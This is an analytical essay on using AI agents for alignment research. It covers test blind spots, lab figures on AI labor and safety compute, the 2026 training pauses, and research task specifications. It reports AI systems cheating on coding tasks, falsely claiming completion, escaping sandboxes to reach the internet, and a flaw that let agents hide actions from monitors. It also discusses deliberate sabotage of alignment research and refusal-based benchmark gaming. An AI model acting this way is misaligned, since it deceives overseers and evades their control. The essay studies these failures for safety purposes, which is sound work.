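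The evidence for this part of the argument is thin. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that AI errors are common, but they include only the errors that people caught. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify. Chen and colleagues cite the argument when they warn that their results on measurable alignment failures may not generalize to open-ended research.

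### Ten tests with a shared blind spot

Errors in combining results can greatly change the final assessment. Suppose a laboratory has ten tests for misalignment, and each one misses a misaligned system 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a misaligned system is of a kind that all ten tests miss for the same reason. Perhaps they all rely on a model having a stable personality across situations, and this one doesn't. Each test still misses 10% of misaligned systems overall, but all ten now miss the same system about 5% of the time, which is 500 million times as often as if the tests were independent.

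Before testing, the laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is misaligned. If aligned systems always pass and a misaligned one passes every test with probability m, the risk that remains after a clean result is

risk = 0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

With independent tests, m is 10⁻¹⁰ and the remaining risk is about one in 40 billion. With the shared blind spot, m is 0.05 and the risk is 0.01 / 0.81, or about 1.2%. The table shows how the risk falls as the system passes more tests.

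| Tests passed | Risk if tests fail independently | Risk with a 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 1.24% |
| 10 | 0.0000000025% | 1.23% |

With the blind spot, the last eight tests hardly change the risk. A thousand more tests of the same kind would leave it at 1.2%, however quickly AI agents could run them. One more test that also misses 10% of misaligned systems, but doesn't share the blind spot, would reduce it to about 0.12%. Finding that test would be a much better use of the laboratory's effort.

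In practice, nobody would know that the figure was 5%. At 10%, the ten tests would always miss the same systems, so together they would catch no more than one test would. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the connections between results can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, all the studies that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once. An agent could pick out a few key studies to make the connections easier to follow, but then people would have to trust its choice.

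In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured something similar with AI reviewers. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so using several reviewers helped a lot. In all seven of the errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms, and planted errors may differ from real ones. But the missing experiments in Claude Fable 5's work were omissions too, and a safety assessment could easily be flawed because nobody thought to run a test it needed.

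### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

Carlsmith covers a wider range of failures. He says people may fail to get excellent alignment research from AI systems that are capable of it. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples to train on and few experts to give feedback. Someone also has to do the tedious work of adapting AI systems to the job. Even if the systems produce good research, the laboratory may give it too little time, computing power or staff.

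Carlsmith also considers deliberate sabotage, which Bowkis and colleagues set aside. A system that secretly wanted power might do poor work on purpose, or withhold good ideas while appearing to do its best. Even a reviewer who could tell good research from bad would struggle to notice ideas that the system never offered. Carlsmith thinks the first systems able to do alignment research may well not sabotage it, and that people might be able to detect or prevent sabotage if they do. He finds the prospect of getting alignment research from a hostile system frightening and would want it to be a temporary measure at most.

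His optimism depends on how people judge different kinds of research. They judge what he calls "number-go-up" work by whether a score improved. They judge "normal science" by whether the experiment was sound and the explanation fits the data, which is less exact but has a good record in fields such as biology. For conceptual research, they have little to go on except thinking and arguing. His main examples are philosophy and forecasting the distant future, and people have persistently disagreed about both.

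Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the middle group. Experiments on AI models give researchers unusually good access to what they study, and often run at computer speed. The rest of the research is conceptual, such as working out how a future system could go wrong before anyone can test it. He expects people to automate the experimental work first, then use a lot of it to learn how to judge the conceptual work.

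For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the system, using various checking methods. If a method led them to the right answers, it would have helped people judge work beyond their own expertise. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods helped people find them.

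This order of work is sensible and isn't circular, since one can build an AI system that does physics without first doing much physics. But every such experiment needs a case where somebody knows the answer, so the laboratory would still have to judge whether a method that worked for string theory also works for a safety argument about a new kind of AI. Bowkis and colleagues consider this sort of inference hard to supervise.

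Carlsmith agrees that assembling evidence into a safety case is partly conceptual. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without major conceptual advances for the first AI system that matches top human alignment researchers. So he disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mostly about how large that last step is. Experiments can make it smaller by ruling out checking methods that fail even when the answer is known, but nobody has shown how much of it would remain.

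### Whether checking is easier than inventing

People can often check an answer that they couldn't have found. A proof may take years to discover and a day to read. Wen and colleagues found that their agents' weak-to-strong methods were much quicker to verify than to invent. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took about 14 hours on average to write a paper, and the AI judge took about half an hour to grade one.

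Carlsmith describes a more general argument. Researchers judge their own work as they go, so anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI must also think people can recognise good alignment research. If people can, they should also be able to recognise it when an AI system produces it.

Most of this evidence comes from cases where someone had already done the hardest part of the checking. Wen and colleagues had a fixed score and fresh data to test the methods on. The half-hour grading depended on conditions scientists had written for each problem and then edited in 112 places. The graders in the two case studies were confident in their verdicts, but they had spent months on the questions beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues say such grading takes an expert days, which is one reason they studied only two papers.

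Rejecting a paper is also easier than approving one, because a reviewer needs to find only one fatal flaw to reject it but has to rule out all of them to be sure it is sound. Both papers in the case studies were bad, so the AI reviewer that rejected every draft may have been a good judge, or it may reject any paper it is given. A safety assessment requires the harder task of approving work.

Reviewers usually have good evidence that a fellow researcher is trying to get the right answer, but they have much less for an AI system. Carlsmith compares the situation to checking an employee's code, where a review that reliably finds honest mistakes may miss a bug the employee hid on purpose. How much the review proves therefore depends on what the reviewer knows about the employee. People also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, even when humans wrote it.

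Human review is itself a low standard to compare AI with. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a trial in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. NeurIPS, where the case-study authors had submitted their own papers, has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. The survey also describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an AI agent and people agreed on 86%. A third check of the claims they disagreed on found errors by both the agent and the people.

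A laboratory shouldn't demand that AI research be free of errors, since human research never has been. For most findings, it makes sense to ask whether people and AI together make fewer serious mistakes than people alone would in the same window. They could well make fewer, particularly in experiments that others can repeat. But the comparison doesn't help much with blind spots. If all the evidence for a system's safety depends on one false assumption, it doesn't matter that the average study was better than a human one.

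Checking is probably easier than inventing for experiments with clear results, but it may not be for judgements about what those results imply. A laboratory needs both the experiments and the judgements before it can rely on a new system.

### How lack of trust limits a window's output

Checking bad work takes time too. Suppose fifty reviewers can check 1,000 researcher-months of AI work each month, but only a fifth of it is sound. If they accept all the sound work, they get 200 usable researcher-months each month and spend most of their time on work they reject.

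Reviewers will also accept some flawed research. If they catch 90% of it, they still accept 80 of the 800 flawed researcher-months. The accepted research then totals 280 researcher-months, of which 29% is flawed, and nobody knows which part. Later studies may build on the flawed part.

The reviewers could check a second time everything they accept. If the second review catches 90% of the flaws that the first one missed, the flawed share falls to about 4%. The extra checking reduces the sound output from 200 researcher-months a month to about 156. If both reviews miss the same flaws, the laboratory loses this output without reducing the flawed share.

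Better agents would help more. If four-fifths of their work were sound instead of one-fifth, the same fifty people, reviewing each piece once, would accept 800 sound researcher-months and 20 flawed ones each month, so only 2.4% of the accepted work would be flawed. The laboratory would get as much sound research in one month as it previously got in four.

With the weaker agents, keeping the window open for an extra month adds 200 sound researcher-months and 80 flawed ones. Carlsmith still considers extra time extremely valuable, because rushing all this research during an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous. Time is most valuable if people use it to raise the share of sound work or to find tests with different blind spots. If the laboratory in the earlier example only ran more of the same tests, it could wait a year and still face a 1.2% risk.

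## What laboratories' records show about AI labor, computing and pauses

AI companies now run many research agents, and since September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how they use them. Each company chose its own measures and they use different units, so their figures are hard to compare. But the figures suggest that AI labor has grown much faster than the pace of research has.

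### How much AI labor the companies use

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, based on a scale from Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic counts as Claude leading the work, AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person takes part. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

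Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

Even a perfectly accurate rating wouldn't measure how much research Anthropic finishes. If people did as much work as before and Claude's 26% share was additional, total output would have risen by about 35%. If Claude did work that people would otherwise have done, and they spent the time supervising it, output might not have risen at all.

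Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, and another reviews the transcripts afterwards. The second monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week, which implies that agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. It passes about 50 of the most urgent cases to people each week, so they see about one transcript in every one or two million this way. Both monitors look for threats, not for mistakes in the research. The figures don't show how much of the agents' work people check before they use it.

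OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives running time instead. Before June 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. An agent may achieve much more or much less than a person in eight hours, so this doesn't mean the agents did three times as much research.

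OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As Fortune (2026) noted, the company judged this by its own metrics. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure leaves out failed tasks and those with no clear outcome, and an AI classifier sorted the tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

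These agents still need a good deal of steering. OpenAI reports the share of tasks with an intervention but not how long the interventions took, which matters more for a safety window. One person can direct dozens of agents if steering each through a day's work takes five minutes, but only four if it takes two hours.

### Whether research has sped up as much

The best evidence on the pace of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere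 from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report published with the model) found no sustained doubling of pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts that card's estimate at 1.5 or more and the estimate in a later card for Haiku 5.5 at about 1.7. METR reached 1.9 on Anthropic's benchmark index after adding models the company had not yet released.

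METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the change. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this figure is also very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

Staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's. METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May 2026 for its sample size and framing, and because people tend to answer such questions inaccurately.

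Both figures could still be roughly right. If research output rises with the cube root of labor, as Ho and Whitfill's spending figures imply, twelve times the labor would make research only about 2.3 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate, but one of the numbers comes from a Slack poll, so the match may be a coincidence.

METR's estimate is a rough measurement of g_c, the speed-up in capability research. A safety window that would have lasted 24 months at the earlier pace would last 12 at twice that pace, and between 8 and 18 across METR's range. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for safety research. If Anthropic's safety research hasn't also doubled in speed, the company now does less of it for each step in capabilities than it did a year ago.

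That inference depends on the benchmark index tracking progress toward dangerous systems, which is doubtful. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more kinds of research. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and isn't confident in that conclusion.

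Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

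### More code, and the wait for review

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented internal evidence of how AI was speeding up its own development. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and that human code review had become the constraint. Anthropic compared this constraint to Amdahl's law.

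The amount of code can therefore be a misleading measure of research speed. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and every finding takes the same mix of code and other work. If AI wrote the code instantly and for free, they could spend all their time on the other work and produce twice as many findings, using twice as much code. Any further increase in code would have to come from writing more code per finding. This argument comes up in a discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa of METR, who tried to estimate Anthropic's research speed from its code output. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

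Software outside the AI companies shows a similar gap. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. Safety research has no equivalent of a download count, but it has the same steps between writing code and finishing something useful, and people still do many of them.

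The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its available computing had grown a great deal since 2025. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from agents and how much from the added computing. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and probably favor those they expect the agents to do well.

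A controlled trial avoids these problems. In one by METR, which Cotra described in her interview with 80,000 Hours, software developers did their tasks either with AI or without it, and they were slower with it. She didn't expect that to remain true, and the models have improved a great deal since, but the trial is a reason not to treat heavy use of agents as proof of a speed-up. The companies could run similar trials on their own research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observes that, for now, the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

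### Safety's share of the computing

Neither Anthropic's index nor OpenAI's running time separates safety research from other work. However, Anthropic reported that in the week of July 13–20, 2026, about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, safety's share was about 12%.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the second number as the share of all research computing that AI-driven work used. Soni, Raj and Mint all describe it instead as safety's share of AI-driven research, which is probably right. If so, Anthropic's agents devote twice as large a share of computing to safety as its research does overall.

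Anthropic's 12% is far higher than the 0.1% in Cotra's example of 100 workers out of 100,000. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents all used the same amount of computing, about 3,600 would have been working on safety. The comparison is rough because the agent count comes from August and some work uses many more chips than other work. Anthropic warns that computing is an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research takes a lot of human time and few chips.

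But Cotra was worried about what companies would do at the height of competition, and one week in July can't show that. She told 80,000 Hours that large companies find sudden changes difficult, so she would like them to raise safety's share of AI labor steadily as the systems improve. She also wants honest reports on how much human labor, internal AI use and fine-tuning goes to safety. Anthropic's weekly figure is a start on such reports, though it doesn't commit the company to anything in future weeks.

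Wiblin suggested that governments could require companies to spend a certain share on safety, or that companies could agree on one among themselves. Cotra thought an agreement to spend half of all computing on safety would probably run into antitrust law. A legal requirement would need a definition of safety research, and regulators with enough technical knowledge to tell whether a team's work met it. Anthropic counted computing as capability work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. A company that counted such computing as safety work could report a higher share without changing what it did.

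The wording of OpenAI's Superalignment pledge had a similar weakness. The pledge covered only computing secured by July 2023, so even if the team had received its full 20%, its share would have shrunk as the company bought more. If OpenAI's computing grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's AI computing, the promised amount would have been about 0.6% of the total by July 2026 and less than 0.2% by the end of the four-year project. A pledge meant to cover a safety window needs to be a share of the computing a company has during that window.

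In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI writes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. It gives no figure for how much of its agents' time goes to safety.

### Buying AI labor from outside the companies

If the companies give safety too little AI labor, outside groups could try to buy their own. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries when she worked there. She thought most of the money might need to go to model access or rented chips within a few years, because AI systems could by then do the research better than most of the people the grants funded.

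In August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of model time a day at public prices, and those in the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, an outside group would pay about $150,000 per person to match the median and at least $1.75 million per person to match the top tenth. OpenAI doesn't pay public prices for its own models, so its researchers can use them much more freely than a nonprofit's could.

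The price of AI labor could also rise just when outsiders most need it. A company that can use its chips to train a more powerful model will charge a lot to use them for someone else's research. Cotra suggests that funders hedge by holding investments that gain value when computing becomes expensive, such as Nvidia shares. They could also buy chips, rent them out for ordinary business and take them back for safety research when it is most needed.

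Suppose a funder sets aside $1 billion for computing, and the price of computing then rises fourfold. If the funder kept the money in cash, it can buy a quarter of what it had planned. If it put half into an investment that also rose fourfold, it has $2.5 billion and can buy five-eighths. If it hedged fully by putting all the money into that investment, it can buy the whole amount. Real shares won't follow computing prices so closely, and could fall if investors decided that AI spending had gone too far.

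A hedge also doesn't help if the companies refuse to sell. Cotra expected that in early crunch time the leaders would be within about a month of one another, and that competition would keep them selling their models. She was much less sure that they would keep selling later, when a company that pulled ahead might keep its best systems to itself. A funder with its own chips would still need a deal to run the newest models on them.

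Companies have since kept some strong models back. Anthropic strictly limited access to Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. Its successor for general use, Claude Fable 5, cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 and was designed to give weaker answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. That restriction may also hinder outside safety researchers, because much of their work resembles AI development. By November, METR had identified three more models that Anthropic had trained since the summer and used internally but not released.

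Funders may also be slow to act. At Cotra's organisation, a junior employee usually brought a grant proposal to a manager, and it then went through up to four layers of approval. She thought nobody would trust that process with a billion-dollar purchase of AI labor. Wiblin imagined a funder delaying because it feared spending $10 billion on a false alarm. A funder that hadn't automated much of its own work would find the decision especially hard, since its staff would have little direct experience of how useful the systems had become.

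Cotra would prepare by regularly testing how much of each grantee's work AI can do and by tracking AI spending separately from other grants. If AI turned out to be especially good at mathematics, for example, a funder could support more mathematical safety research, provided the mathematics was useful for safety and not just cheap to produce.

### What stopped during the 2026 pauses

A pause adds calendar time to a safety window, but the value of that time depends on whether AI systems keep working. For example, a company might have 1,000 researchers, 50 of them on safety, and 3.1 agent-months of work for every human month, the ratio at OpenAI. For simplicity, this example counts an agent-month as a researcher-month. If a one-month pause stops only capability research, the safety team and its agents complete 205 researcher-months of work. If the agents have to stop too, the team completes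 50. If the company moves all its agents to safety, the total is 3,150, though 50 people probably couldn't check that much work.

OpenAI's first pause came after it discovered on July 20, 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It briefly shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while other research continued. Between July 20 and August 6, OpenAI used most of the reinforcement learning computing for the Astra class, its strongest models, to test new safety and security measures. *Path to Astra*, another OpenAI publication from September 2026, reports that the company restarted its largest planned run on August 28.

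A second restriction began on August 7, when OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and limited work on it to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decrease.

These percentages imply that the other models had been using almost three times as much computing as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. So the restriction slowed work on one class of model without freeing many chips. OpenAI concluded that computing will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when new controls arrive, but its figures don't separate safety research from other uses. Cotra hoped a partial pause would free labor for protective work. A company that wants that will have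 to decide how its chips are used, because otherwise its researchers will find their own uses for them.

Anthropic also paused some work in August. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This was narrower than a pause in model development. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for its three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October.

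OpenAI's September pause came closest to stopping AI labor itself. After a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI announced that it would pause training, evaluation and any tool use by its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A model without tools can still answer questions, but it can't run code or experiments, so it can't do most of what a research agent does. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It ended on October 1, so it must have begun around September 20, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2.

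Those 11 days included eight working days, or 400 days of human work for a safety team of fifty. At the August ratio, the team would also have lost up to 1,240 agent-workdays, depending on how much of the work weaker models could take over. The pause was about half as long as one of the three-week research steps discussed earlier, so it gave very little extra time to a project that depends on a long chain of experiments.

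Some agents did keep working during the pause. OpenAI had teams of them try to break out of its restricted research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services. Some of these weaknesses would have let agents reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems before it resumed training. These agents may have run on weaker models, or OpenAI may have made an exception for its strongest ones. In either case, the company used AI labor for a specific safety task with a clear measure of success, which was whether an agent could escape.

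OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, with internet access blocked during training. It announced this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI control, disclosed several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

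## Preparing research tasks that AI systems can start at once

OpenAI could put agents to work during its September pause because their task, escaping from a restricted environment, had an obvious test. Most safety questions take longer to prepare. Someone has to decide exactly what to find out, collect data, get earlier methods running and agree on what would count as success. If a laboratory starts this work only when the safety window opens, its agents have nothing to do until people finish it.

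If preparation takes up the first three weeks of a twelve-week window, the laboratory loses a quarter of its calendar time. It loses slightly less of its AI labor, about 21% if the supply doubles every four months, because the supply is smallest in the early weeks. But a project that consists of three-week steps loses a whole step. Doing the preparation a month earlier takes the same human effort and uses none of the window.

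A task specification is a written research problem that is complete enough for work to start immediately. A laboratory may need many of them. Chen and colleagues gave five agents up to 48 hours for each alignment failure. At that rate, 1,000 agents could work on 200 specifications at once and finish them within two days, while a laboratory with a dozen specifications could use only 60 agents. Longer tasks would keep agents busy for longer, but a team that writes a few specifications a week could still delay the research.

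### What goes into a specification

A complete specification has nine parts: the question, the data, baseline results from existing methods, a measure of success, a held-out test the agents never see, a list of forbidden shortcuts, a computing budget, a stopping rule, and the decision the result will inform.

The briefings in the August study covered most of these. Chen and colleagues described each failure as a specific behavior, named the benchmarks, gave the model's current score on each with a hint about how to raise it, and listed the rules. They never showed the agents a test question. For hallucination, they wrote that a model answering from a document must assert only what the document supports, while staying useful.

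The decision that a task is meant to inform is the easiest part to leave out, because agents can work without it, but it determines how precise the answer has to be. A team choosing which method to try on a larger model needs only a rough ranking, while a team deciding whether to release that model needs much stronger evidence.

Preparation also includes checking that the chosen models and benchmarks can show improvement. Chen and colleagues used a model to study a given failure only if it scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark before training. A score above 0.9 leaves little to improve, and a score near zero may mean that the model lacks an ability the test requires. For each candidate benchmark, they also read about 25 examples and 25 of the model's responses. They checked that the labels were right, that the test provoked the intended behavior rather than confusion, that it differed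 from the other benchmarks, and that it ran in about half an hour. People can do nearly all of this before a window opens.

### Loose directions and detailed ideas

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents on the weak-to-strong problem. They gave each agent in one team a different, loosely worded research direction and gave the other team none. The team with directions improved much faster and ended with a higher score. Agents without directions soon settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

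More detailed guidance seemed to hurt the agents' performance. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse. Many of the ideas clustered around the same approaches, and others sounded principled but failed in practice. A fixed sequence of research steps also did worse than no sequence, because it led agents to start full training runs before they had tested an idea with little compute. Both observations come from development runs, and Wen and colleagues did not confirm them at full scale.

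Adding some detail to a task may help if it leaves the method open. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared four levels of direction, from a broad field to a narrow scope. In preliminary experiments, slightly more specific directions led agents to ideas closer to those in human papers. Ideas that resemble human papers aren't necessarily useful, but the result is consistent with giving each agent its own area and letting it decide what to do there.

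Agents also benefit from having existing findings to build on, though the evidence is weak. In the August study's search on sycophancy, agents without internet access closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with a literature review and 20.7% without one. As with the shared forum, this comparison rests on single runs, and chance could explain the difference. Still, a literature review and a shared folder take little effort to prepare. Chen and colleagues had four AI agents write the review, and Wen and colleagues found that sharing worked best when each agent had a full local copy of the others' findings to browse.

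### Why one benchmark is not enough

The clearest lesson from the August study is that a single benchmark can be a poor measure of progress. Chen and colleagues had one team reduce prompt injection using only one benchmark, while their other teams had at least three. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two prompt-injection benchmarks that the agents hadn't used, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that training made the model worse.

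The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents and gave each team a different benchmark. On the three benchmarks, the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team hadn't used, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. A laboratory with only one benchmark would have recorded several large successes without learning that the methods made almost no difference on other benchmarks.

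*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) turns this into a general rule: test on held-out proxies (other measures of the same goal) as well as held-out examples from the measure used in training. New examples alone can fail, as Wen and colleagues found. In mathematics, their agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. Tricks that exploited this kind of accidental pattern also worked on the harder held-out questions, because the pattern was there too.

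A held-out test therefore needs to come from a different source but measure the same problem. Chen and colleagues distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because a user told it to. A fix for one may not work for the other, so a test of lying on instruction would be a poor way to judge a fix for lying under pressure.

### Measures or ideas

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they start from a human researcher's idea. They ran 30 searches that each began with one of the human proposals and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were about the same. On jailbreaks, they also gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. This made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and the teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead.

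Together with the benchmark experiments, this suggests that people should spend more of their preparation time on measures than on ideas. Wen and colleagues similarly conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

Agents also seem to need the most help with designing measures. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, researchers at Meta asked an agent to build benchmarks hard enough to challenge research agents. Without guidance, it built one on which its own model scored 90 out of 100. With a one-sentence instruction from a person to test whether AI can judge replies to peer reviewers, the score was still 84.4. With a detailed specification and selected source material, the score fell to 43.5, and the benchmark passed all five AI quality checks. These benchmarks had only ten tasks each, and the unguided result comes from a single run. But the *Reconstruct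 Human Research Decisions* study supports the same conclusion, since agents had particular trouble reconstructing the ideas behind benchmark and evaluation papers.

The case against preparing ideas is weaker than the case for preparing measures. In the August study, agents without a human proposal still began by reading a survey of published methods, which are mostly human ideas too. Chen and colleagues accept that their experiment tests only whether it matters who chooses the direction, not whether human ideas help. There was existing literature to draw on for all the failures, and a researcher's idea might be worth far more on a problem that has none. The failed ideas in the April study aren't evidence against experienced researchers' ideas, because Claude wrote them.

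Agents may also miss directions that a person would think of. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared about 220,000 AI-generated ideas in 155 research areas with human papers. The AI ideas were more alike, stayed closer to the papers the agents had started from, and covered fewer of the topics that became prominent the following year. Chen and colleagues got their agents to explore further by accepting only methods that another model judged surprising. In audits, the resulting method for power seeking was much safer than the one found by ordinary search, but the resulting method for sycophancy was less safe.

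A laboratory can leave the methods to its agents when a failure has a known literature. People can probably contribute more by choosing what to measure and suggesting a few directions that the literature doesn't contain.

### A specification for reducing deception

The table adapts the August study's deception task. MASK and DeceptionBench are public benchmarks. MASK uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then tests whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. This example adds the honesty-instruction baseline, the check on refusals, the limit of 40 methods and the decision.

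| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Which training method does most to stop Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, from stating what it believes to be false when a user puts pressure on it? |
| Data | Public question sets, fixed templates and the model's own answers |
| Baselines | The untrained model, the same model with an instruction to be honest, and the best published training method |
| Measure | Geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three parts of MASK: known facts, passages to continue and requests for disinformation. A method fails if knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following drops significantly, or if the model refuses more harmless requests |
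| Held-out test | DeceptionBench, which gives the model different reasons to deceive, followed by an open-ended audit and a trial on the larger Gemma-2-9B |
| Forbidden shortcuts | Using or imitating benchmark questions, copying a stronger model's answers, resubmitting an unchanged method |
| Computing budget | Five agents for 48 hours, with half an hour on one H200 chip for each method |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 48 hours, or sooner if 40 methods in a row bring no improvement |
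| Decision | Whether to try the winning method on an early version of the next large model |

The full budget is 240 agent-hours, or about $960 in model use at $4 an hour. Chen and colleagues report that the best method closed 82% of the gap on the original version of this task. The honesty instruction is a useful baseline because it costs almost nothing. One human researcher in the study pointed to previous tests in which such an instruction improved honesty under pressure by about 9 to 12 points, so a training method ought to beat that.

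The laboratory should also write down in advance what result would justify the larger trial. A small positive score wouldn't be enough. In the August study, a method that barely raised the benchmark score also made the model more deceptive, with an audit score of 8.1 out of 10 compared with 7.5 for the untrained model.

A poor measure alone could spoil this task. Suppose the score counted only false statements. Under pressure, the original model answers 60 of 100 questions truthfully and 40 falsely. An agent then trains it to decline 90 questions and answer the other ten truthfully. The model now gets a perfect score because it makes no false statements, but it gives 50 fewer truthful answers.

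Agents do find this shortcut. In the jailbreak experiment that used a single benchmark, HarmBench, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case across the three teams, the trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, while the required minimum was 58%.

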